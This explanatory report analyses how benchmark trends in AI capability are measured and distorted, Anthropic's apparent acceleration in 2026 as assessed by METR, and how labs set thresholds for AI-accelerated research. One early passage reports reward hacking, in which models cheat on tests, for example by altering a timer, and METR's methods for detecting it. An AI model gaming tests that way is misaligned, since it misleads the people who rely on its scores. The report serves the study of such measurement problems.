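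Developers can also raise a score without using any test questions, by training on similar tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) doesn't treat this as misconduct, but it makes models hard to compare. Newer models appeared to get higher MMLU scores from the same training compute. When the researchers gave all the models the same task-specific training before testing them, old and new models followed the same relationship between compute and score. Most abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly no longer did, including some whose sudden appearance could not be explained by the choice of metric. If developers gradually do more of this training, capability will seem to grow faster than it does.

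The scoring may be faulty. SWE-bench runs automated tests to decide whether a model has fixed a bug, and some of the original tests rejected correct solutions. In 2024, OpenAI paid software developers to check the tasks and published a cleaner subset, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the subset. A chart that joined the two versions would show the score doubling with no change in the model. The cleaner benchmark can still overstate how useful models are. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions written by recent AI agents.

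Models sometimes pass tests by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model told to make a program faster might alter the timer instead. In 2025, METR found that o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on RE-Bench, where it could often see the scoring code, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on HCAST. METR now uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for suspicious attempts, and several people decide whether to rescore them. Without such checks, a model that was better at finding loopholes could appear to be better at research.

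### The wrong number or the wrong model

Reflection 70B is the clearest case of a jump that outsiders could not reproduce. Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced it on 5 September 2024 as the best open model in the world. It was a version of Meta's Llama trained further to find and correct its own mistakes. The announced scores included 89.9% on MMLU, 79.7% on MATH (a set of competition problems) and 99.2% on GSM8K.

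Within days, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that the published model did worse than Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and gave testers access to a private version, which performed better. But users found signs that this version was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, denied this. His review in October found a bug in the scoring code, and the corrected results were about 70% on MATH and 95% on GSM8K.

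In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but it belonged to an unreleased experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The public version later entered the ranking in 32nd place. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so the number was accurate, but many readers thought it described the model they could download. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy in the way it expected developers to, and changed its rules.

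Selection may also have inflated the score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of LMArena, found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

In both cases, independent tests of the public model exposed the problem quickly. Such tests are harder to arrange when a developer shares a model only with selected partners or keeps it internal.

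### Which errors bend a trend

An error that raises every model's score by the same amount does not harm a baseline, because it changes neither the slope nor the residuals. The errors in Reflection 70B's and Maverick's scores each affected only one model. Such errors create false outliers, which an analyst can correct or remove without changing the rest of the series.

Errors that grow over time are more dangerous because they look like a change in the trend's slope. Examples are more training on test-like tasks, steadily better harnesses, a shift towards benchmarks that suit new models, and more skilful cheating. METR's regularisation mistake is another example, because its effect depended on how strong the model was. Removing the most suspicious model does little to correct these errors. The analyst has to retest or rescore older models under the new conditions, which is often impossible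 because the developers have withdrawn them.

A second index is less useful for confirming a jump if it shares the first one's errors. Suppose two indices each average 20 benchmarks and have 10 in common, and every benchmark has an independent error of the same size. The errors of the two indices then have a correlation of 0.5. If each index raises a false alarm 5% of the time, both will do so about 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. Epoch AI's mathematics index, one of the three measures that showed a speed-up in 2024, is a subset of the ECI's benchmarks, according to Lewis. Even two indices with no benchmarks in common can be wrong at the same time if both switch to reasoning tasks just as reasoning models appear.

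The most useful checks for each cause are:

| Cause | Telltale pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Curved scale or all-or-nothing scoring | Gains are largest in the middle of the range, or start suddenly from zero | Convert scores to logits and rescore answers with a continuous measure |
| Changed mix of tests | Growth changes where new benchmarks take over | Refit with only the old benchmarks, then only the new ones |
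| More compute or a better harness | The same model scores higher with a larger budget or different software | Retest old and new models under equal conditions |
| Ceiling | Scores bunch together, or the interval becomes very wide | Add harder tasks and see how much each task matters |
| Analysis error | Another reasonable fitting method gives a different jump | Refit the raw results in several ways |
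| Contamination | The model does much better on public questions than on new ones | Use private or newly written questions |
| Training on test-like tasks | Newer models do better at equal compute, mainly in familiar formats | Give all models the same practice before testing |
| Faulty tests or cheating | Solutions pass automated tests but experts reject them | Read the attempts and have experts judge a sample |
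| False or mistaken report | Outsiders get lower scores | Test the model independently |
| Unreleased special version | The public model ranks far lower | Test the exact version that users receive |

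## What did the baselines show about Anthropic's models in 2026?

Anthropic's models departed from the expected trend twice in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's own trend line. In November, METR concluded from several more months of data, some of it on unreleased models, that the line itself had become about twice as steep. A change in a whole company's pace is much harder to explain from scores than a jump by a single model.

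### Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own chart

Anthropic calculates the AECI much as Epoch AI calculates the ECI, but it uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones. The system card for Mythos Preview, a technical document published with the model, plots these scores over time. Earlier Claude models lie close to a straight line. Judging by eye from the plot, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on 5 February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 on 7 April. The earlier growth rate would have added less than 3 points in those two months, so Mythos Preview was about 5 points above the trend, or about four months ahead of it.

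Whether 5 points is unusual depends on how widely the earlier models scatter around the line. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points and 12 past releases, a 95% prediction interval extends 6.5 points either side of the line, and Mythos Preview would fall inside it. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the interval shrinks to about 4 points either side, and the model would be flagged.

Anthropic also described the change as a ratio of slopes, and the answer depended heavily on where it put the breakpoint:

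| Breakpoint | Growth before, points a year | Growth after | Ratio | Implied lead of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | about 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | about 7 months |

The last column assumes that the steeper line starts on the old one at the breakpoint and runs up to Mythos Preview. The implied leads differ much less than the ratios do. Mythos Preview came more than four months after Opus 4.5 but only two months after Opus 4.6, so the later breakpoint fits the rise into half the time, which makes the ratio larger. A breakpoint one week before the announcement would have produced a far larger ratio still. With so few models after the break, months ahead of trend describes the rise better than a ratio of slopes.

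Results from later models fit the smaller ratio better. At 67.4 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained another 34 points by October. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trend line on METR's November chart rises by only about 29 points a year. That is almost exactly the rate Anthropic had calculated from the Opus 4.5 breakpoint.

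In April, Anthropic said it didn't know whether the trend would continue. Nine days after Mythos Preview, it announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line. An analyst waiting for one more release to confirm a change of slope would have concluded that Mythos Preview was an outlier. A series that tracked only record scores would have left out Opus 4.7.

### What other measures said about Mythos Preview

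Epoch AI's cybersecurity index put Mythos Preview further ahead, at about seven months (90% interval 3 to 13 months). That figure mainly reflects exploiting software flaws. The evidence of a practical gain in finding them was less clear, and a model can be further ahead in one field than in general. The interval also includes the four-month lead on the AECI, so the two results don't conflict.

METR's estimate that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours adds little. A trend that starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubles every 131 days reaches about 16.6 hours on the announcement date, which puts Mythos Preview on trend. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours, the trend reaches only about 10 hours, which puts Mythos Preview three months ahead. In both cases, METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours extends from below the trend to at least seven months ahead of it.

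Time horizons measure growth more reliably than they measure a single model's capability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend holds despite such an error because the error would shift most models together. However, if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test, the doubling time could also be wrong.

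### Could a larger model explain the jump?

Leaked company material described Mythos as a new tier of models, larger than Opus. A large training run could produce a jump like Mythos Preview's without any change in the pace of research. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, four times the compute adds 0.23 units of capability, or between 5 and 6 ECI points. If AECI points are about the same size, that would account for all of Mythos Preview's lead. Using four times the compute predicted by the trend would not have triggered a compute alarm either, because even with the developer's own figures, a run must use about six times the predicted compute to stand out.

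Opus 4.7 is the best evidence for this explanation. Anthropic released it at almost the same time, and it was on the old trend. If Anthropic had found better methods that worked on models of every size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless its training started too early to use them.

The public compute estimates neither support nor refute the idea. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, speculated that training took around 10²⁷ FLOP, which is no more than the industry's trend predicts for April 2026. But the relevant baseline for the scores of Anthropic's models is Anthropic's own compute. Fivefold annual growth from Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 gives about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training with 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore be 1.6 times the company's trend and would explain only about 2 of the 5 points. Both compute figures are guesses that could easily be off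 several-fold.

Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI models had not helped them significantly. It gave some details to outside reviewers but otherwise kept them confidential. The two explanations are compatible. Improvements in pretraining reach users only when a developer pretrains a new model, so a new, larger model would tend to show the effects of size and better methods at once.

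Size probably explains part of the jump and could explain all of it. If only size had changed, later models in the Mythos tier would have improved at the same rate as before, staying a few points above the old trend line. Testing this required several more months of model releases.

### How METR investigated

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It measured the speed-up and AI's share of it, and looked for bottlenecks that could soon end the acceleration. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute, past measurements of how efficient its methods were, staff numbers, surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration met METR's staff often and helped with the analysis.

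In a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages before publication. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free model use.

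METR had reasons to expect no large change. Methods usually become harder to improve, and progress depends heavily on compute, so a clear acceleration would require a remarkable increase in something else. After seeing the internal data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They still disagreed, and said they would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

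### The estimate of 1.9

The main published evidence is the AECI. METR found that Anthropic's progress on this measure had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval is well above 1, random variation around an unchanged trend is unlikely to explain the increase, provided METR's statistical model suits the data.

The choice of breakpoint date matters less here than it did in April, because the Mythos Preview system card had already tried a breakpoint at Opus 4.5, about a month later than METR's breakpoint. Models released after the card are therefore a reasonably fair test of a break in late 2025, but Mythos Preview itself is not.

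The interval leaves out uncertainty about the method of analysis. Lorica reports that when METR analysed the benchmarks in other ways, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. For a single range, something like METR's 1.3 to 3 is better because it reflects the researchers' judgement as well as the scatter.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when models from other developers were included. The ratio for Anthropic's models alone measures how much that company's pace has changed, while the ratio for the wider set is closer to a measure of whether the industry has sped up. If recent growth is the same in both cases, a ratio of 1.4 implies that the earlier trend in the wider set was about a third steeper than Anthropic's. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace partly by catching up with a rate that other developers had already reached.

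### What the unreleased models added

In November, an outsider with a chart of public models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump. METR could test that argument with data on three later models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic identified them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. The data also included an unreleased model from 2022.

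Recent models are especially important because the competing forecasts take time to diverge. In the six months after Mythos Preview, a series would gain less than 8 points at the old rate, but more than 14 at 29 points a year. Scatter could hide much of the gap between the forecasts after two or three months, but less easily after six. Model 4 is therefore more useful for this test than another model from the spring would be.

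Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's later estimate was 1.9 times, higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The increase is small compared with the interval, so it is weak evidence that growth was still speeding up. The unreleased models are stronger evidence against a return to the old slope.

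Not all of the points on METR's chart are independent evidence. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on the chart as public models, and took them to be different versions of those models. They score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public models, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If dprkay is right, each pair shares a pretraining run, so any luck in that run affects two points on the chart.

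### Why METR ruled out faster growth in compute

Anthropic gave METR figures for training compute in many areas, so METR could check compute directly. It was confident that faster scaling of compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute still mattered, but steady fivefold growth in compute adds about the same number of points every year. Compute can explain a steeper line only if it starts to grow by a larger factor.

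Going from about 15 to 29 points a year takes almost 14 extra points. If the two indices' points are again treated as equal, the average value of k from Ho and colleagues implies that the yearly growth factor for compute would have had to be about 30 times larger. Anthropic's compute would have had to grow about 150-fold a year instead of fivefold. Even with the most favourable value of k from Ho and colleagues' three Llama families, it would have had to grow more than 80-fold, which no plausible supply of chips could have supported for a year.

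This argument is weaker against the idea that a larger model caused the April jump. One run at four times the expected compute raises the level once, and METR's sentence about "scaling" may refer only to the rate of growth. dprkay points out that Mythos Preview might also have been on Anthropic's compute trend while Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, were well below it. In that case, the Opus models were the anomalies in compute, and better methods kept their scores on the old trend.

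METR's finding also leaves out some kinds of spending. According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though their analysis does not determine AI's contribution. Hiring is one such input. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest.

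### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in research. It thought AI's contribution had grown over time and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In its published reasoning, METR worked partly by elimination, measuring the acceleration, setting aside faster growth in training compute, and comparing what was left with what staff said about their work. METR also had records of staff numbers, the efficiency of Anthropic's methods and the people behind particular improvements. Outsiders can't use these records to recalculate the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

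Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9 times that rate. If AI provides 80% of the increase, it adds about 0.7, so without AI's contribution Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Employees reported much larger effects. In an informal poll in April, 130 of them reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold from Mythos Preview. By October, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff reported with the earlier Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run.

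Analysts disagree about how to convert individual productivity into the pace of a whole company. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the reported gain, or roughly 40-fold. Greenblatt estimated that a genuine fourfold gain would already speed up progress by about 1.75 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, each of those estimates sets the power and gives a forecast for October:

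| Productivity gain | Overall progress, Anthropic's April estimate | Overall progress, Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.3× | 1.75× |
| 6× | 1.4× | 2.1× |
| 12× | 1.6× | 2.7× |
| 40× | 2× | 4.4× |

METR's results imply that AI sped up work by about 1.7 times, which is between the two forecasts for a 12-fold gain. The survey answers are therefore consistent with METR's estimate, but also with almost any other value in a wide range. The reported gains may also be too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as having every employee do everything at four times the speed.

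Interviewees told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people. Fully autonomous contributions were still minor, though there were some signs that they would soon play a larger role. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

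### One break for each company

A simpler explanation for the steeper line is that Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025, as OpenAI's had a year earlier. nostalgebraist made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, after METR's report came out. Splitting the public ECI by company shows that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also increased by about a factor of two. Anthropic then took the lead.

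Each company therefore has one break, after which growth is roughly linear again. The frontier's growth rate has not doubled twice, to four times its pre-2024 rate. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to AI assistants, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why anyone should attribute Anthropic's similar break to AI assistants, when it could be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later than at OpenAI.

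The argument explains why the two breaks are similar in size, and it fits the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers, some of which had already sped up. Public scores also support it, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Naam similarly thinks that much of Anthropic's public acceleration was catching up with the frontier.

METR's finding on compute doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can increase its total training compute at a steady rate while quickly moving a larger share of it into reinforcement learning. To test the explanation, an analyst needs to know how compute was split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR had data on both that the public has not seen.

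The timing fits less well. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than half a year before its break. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic scaled up reasoning training later, and no public record confirms that it did so at the right time. Similar breaks may also have different causes, since OpenAI's agents were weak in 2024 and Anthropic's were far better by 2026.

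METR and nostalgebraist disagree less about 2025 than about 2026. METR accepts that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. But if those causes doubled Anthropic's growth and lasted, as they seem to have done at OpenAI, almost nothing would be left to attribute to AI in October 2026. AI could account for 80% by then only if the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, leaving the total about the same, or if growth sped up again during 2026, making the single slope of 1.9 an average of slower and faster periods. The second possibility fits METR's caveat that its estimate might be too low because there were signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

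### A jump plus a smaller change in slope

METR's chart has a change in slope and no jump. dprkay asked Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw it in several ways and found that a jump in scores at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well, but a jump alone does not.

dprkay also considered how soon a new model could affect research. Staff need time to learn to use it, and the models they build with it take months to train. Mythos therefore could not have changed the slope on the day it became available inside Anthropic. When dprkay delayed the change in slope until ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, the later growth was 1.69 times the earlier rate. A change that started with Opus 4.5 would not need this delay, since researchers had already been using that model for months.

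The result also depends on which models are included in the same trend line. The later Opus models alone rise by 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos models rise by 27 to 29. The smaller Opus models can't keep gaining at that rate without overtaking the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that Opus was partly catching up through distillation from Mythos. If so, some of the steep growth in a chart of all Claude models is temporary.

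These are the main estimates:

| Source and method | Later growth ÷ earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Mythos Preview system card, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and new slope | 1.63 |
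| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic improved about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and had only recently reached a factor of two. Redrawing a published chart is not a formal test, and with so few models, a line with a jump has extra freedom to fit noise. The exercise still shows that a ratio near 1.6 is as reasonable a reading of the AECI as one near 1.9. Both are accelerations, but the lower one leaves less for AI to explain.

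### A slow start, easy marking and missing evidence

METR says that it may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 was unusually low. If the company's normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, then 29 points a year is an acceleration of only 1.45 times. The early rate may have been low because, by nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic was late to scale up reasoning training. However, Anthropic had been growing a little faster than OpenAI did before OpenAI's own break, so its growth was slow only compared with OpenAI's after that break.

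The AECI also mostly measures performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check, so a company that expanded reinforcement learning would raise its AECI faster than its models' ability to do open-ended work. Internal data from two other companies show how much benchmark results can differ from performance on ordinary work. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

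A gap like this inflates the ratio of slopes only if it widens. Naam argues that it has widened at OpenAI, but comparable figures for Anthropic are not public. METR also mentions the opposite possibility, because AECI growth has at times understated growth in real-world impact.

The redactions are the hardest problem for an outside reader. One Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation, for example, appears in the report only as a "redacted non-AI factor". METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and even researchers who saw everything were unsure how to combine the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially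 damaging and would show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

That is a reasonable defence of secrecy about methods, but it doesn't make the evidence more convincing to people who can't see it. There are some reasons to trust METR's reading. Its researchers did not expect a large acceleration but changed their minds. They also criticised their host, judging that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. Many of METR's conclusions also match McCandlish's own, though McCandlish said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

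There is therefore good evidence that progress on Anthropic's benchmarks accelerated, probably by a factor between 1.4 and 2. The 80% share attributed to AI is much less certain, because it depends on private evidence and a public explanation without AI fits most of the same scores.

### Data that would separate the explanations

More scores alone will be slow to distinguish a jump at Mythos with a slope ratio of 1.63 from a slope ratio of 1.9. Anthropic should gain about 25 points over the next year in the first case and about 29 in the second, and ordinary scatter could hide that 4-point difference. A return to the old rate would be much easier to see, because Anthropic would gain only 15 points.

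Other evidence could distinguish the causes more quickly:

| Explanation | Useful evidence | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | Training compute for each Opus and Mythos model | Models of equal compute stay near the old trend |
| Late scaling of reasoning training | Monthly compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning compute surges just before the break |
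| AI assistance | Research output from comparable teams with different access to AI | Teams with the newest models improve methods faster |
| More staff or spending | Growth in staff, data and experiments | These inputs start growing faster before the scores do |
| Easy marking | Expert-scored results on open-ended work, for old and new models | Progress on this work does not speed up |

OpenAI is a natural comparison because it also uses AI agents heavily. Daily spending by the heaviest users among its researchers roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, according to a company chart that dprkay cites. If AI assistance sped up Anthropic, OpenAI's internal models should show a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024. If they instead stay on the line that began in 2024 despite similar use of AI, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes much stronger. Public models may not be enough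 for this test, as they were not at Anthropic.

The dates on the charts also need checking. If an analyst dated older models by release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the newest models would appear too early. A typical two-month delay between the end of training and release would then add almost 5 points to their lead over the trend, as much as the whole Mythos jump. Dating every model by the end of training would prevent this.

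Anthropic could release some of this without revealing the size of its runs or how it trains its models. For example, it could publish an index of compute growth that starts at 100, with separate lines for pretraining and reinforcement learning. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress.

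## How large a departure should trigger action?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised extra precautions once AI speeds up AI research by a certain amount. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor all of its internal AI development. Google DeepMind ties its threshold to a set level of security. A threshold that is too low would trigger such measures whenever a model beat the trend by chance, while one that is too high would delay them until after the models they were meant for had arrived.

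### Three companies, three thresholds

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the policies in force in July:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 |
| Speed-up | 2× | 5× | "Substantially accelerating" |
| Baseline | Rate expected without significant AI contributions | Progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
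| Duration | One year | Several months | Not stated |
| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the speed-up | Developers used the model to speed up their work |

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, more compute and better methods each contribute a factor of 3 in a baseline year, or 9 together, so a year at double the rate would bring a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

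Anthropic has also changed its baseline. Until version 3.0 of its policy (February 2026), it compared progress with 2018–2024. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. The new baseline is the pace of progress without AI. This makes the threshold harder to reach, because speed-ups unrelated to AI now raise the baseline too. METR's estimates imply growth at 1.9 times the old rate with AI and about 1.2 times without it, which puts Anthropic's actual pace at 1.9 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.6 times the new baseline.

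OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of going from o1 to o3 in four weeks. It released those models about 19 weeks apart, and a fifth of that is just under four weeks. But their first previews came only about 14 weeks apart, which would make the threshold less than three weeks.

Google DeepMind doesn't specify how large a speed-up counts as substantial. Speed-ups of 1.3 times and 5 times could both qualify, so outsiders can't show whether the company has crossed its threshold.

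### Twelve months ahead of trend

Twice the rate and five times the rate sound very different, but Anterola and colleagues show that they can represent the same amount of extra progress. The lead over the old trend is:

months ahead of trend = (speed-up − 1) × months sustained

Anthropic's threshold gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's gives (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months as well. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold is twice as high, at 24 months.

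The equivalence also holds for quantities that grow by a constant factor. If a quantity normally grows ninefold a year, three months at five times the rate multiply it by 9^1.25 = 15.6, compared with 9^0.25 = 1.7 at the normal rate. The result is nine times the normal one, as it is after a year at twice the rate, when the quantity grows by a factor of 81 instead of 9. The two thresholds still differ in how much time they leave for a response, because an analyst would have a year to notice the slower acceleration but only one or two frontier releases to notice the faster one.

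### An estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought that describing the speed-up as about twofold would have been more informative than saying only that it was below two.

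METR's criticism is fair. Over a year, the difference between an acceleration of 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is 0.03 years of baseline progress, or 11 days. On the AECI that is about half a point, far less than the ordinary scatter between models. METR's interval for the acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8, is more than 40 times as wide as that difference. Anthropic had a reason to put its best guess below the threshold, but its public wording presented a near tie as a clear result. METR thought it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

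The August report was also somewhat out of date when it appeared, because it covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier. At double the pace, a report that is a month old misses as much progress as used to take two months.

On 10 November, Anthropic changed its answer and stated, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current models. Its policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, had read METR's assessment alongside the policy and also thought that Anthropic appeared to have met the threshold.

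### A rule that outsiders could apply

Outsiders can't check a company's expectations, so Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that uses only scores and dates. They define a company's recent rate of progress as:

rate = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between the two models

A company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the company's baseline slope and the two models are at least three months apart. If the previous frontier model is less than three months old, the analyst uses the one before it instead. The rule is meant as a minimum that all three companies could accept, and any company may adopt a stricter one.

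Anterola and colleagues applied it to Mythos Preview, using scores read from the chart in Anthropic's system card. Opus 4.6 was only 61 days older, so they went back to Opus 4.5:

- Recent rate: (161 − 145) points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year
- Baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet: (138 − 122) points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year
- Ratio: 43.6 ÷ 16.4 = 2.66

Mythos Preview therefore did not cross the threshold of five. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 instead gives a ratio of 3.29, still well short of it. To reach a ratio of five over 134 days, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175.

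That score would have put it more than 17 months ahead of trend, which exposes a weakness in the rule. Five times the baseline slope equals a 12-month lead only if the models are exactly three months apart, and a longer gap requires a larger lead. Steady progress at less than five times the baseline rate would never trigger the rule, so a company could progress at four times its baseline rate for a year and end up three years ahead of trend without triggering it. Anthropic's growth in 2026 also falls far short of the rule's threshold, though it led the company to declare its own threshold met. A limit of 12 months ahead of trend, reached over any period of up to a year, would fix this weakness and keep the size of lead that Anterola and colleagues derived. By that measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, counting from Opus 4.5.

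### How much the ratio can move

Suppose each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is then 2.5 × √2 = 3.5 points. Over 134 days, that equals 9.6 points a year, or 0.6 in the ratio. If we treat the baseline as exact, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.5 to 3.8.

The baseline also comes from just two scores. Allowing for the same error in those scores widens the interval to between 1.4 and 5.2, so a verdict of "not crossed" is likely but not certain. Fitting a line through the scores of all the older Claude models would improve the baseline with little effort.

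Measuring growth from a single predecessor causes a similar problem, because a weak predecessor makes the next model look fast. Anthropic fitted a trend line with a break at Opus 4.5 and found growth of 28.8 points a year afterwards. If that line ended at Mythos Preview's score, it started at about 150, while Anterola and colleagues read Opus 4.5's score as 145. Measuring from 150 instead of 145 lowers the ratio from 2.66 to about 1.8. Small errors in reading the chart also change the ratio. Scoring Opus 4.6 at 153 instead of 152 lowers the two-month ratio from 3.29 to 2.93.

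The choice of baseline years has the largest effect:

| Baseline | Points a year | Ratio for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| All developers' frontier before April 2024 (ECI) | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Anthropic before Opus 4.5, fitted line | 15.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic since October 2025 | 29 | 1.5 |

The top row is only a rough guide because it treats ECI and AECI points as equal. Anterola and colleagues would accept either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone as the baseline period. Including the earlier years could put a model over the threshold that would otherwise count as an ordinary speed-up. Any agreement on "five times" would therefore also have to specify the baseline years.

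### Baselines, dates, companies and causes

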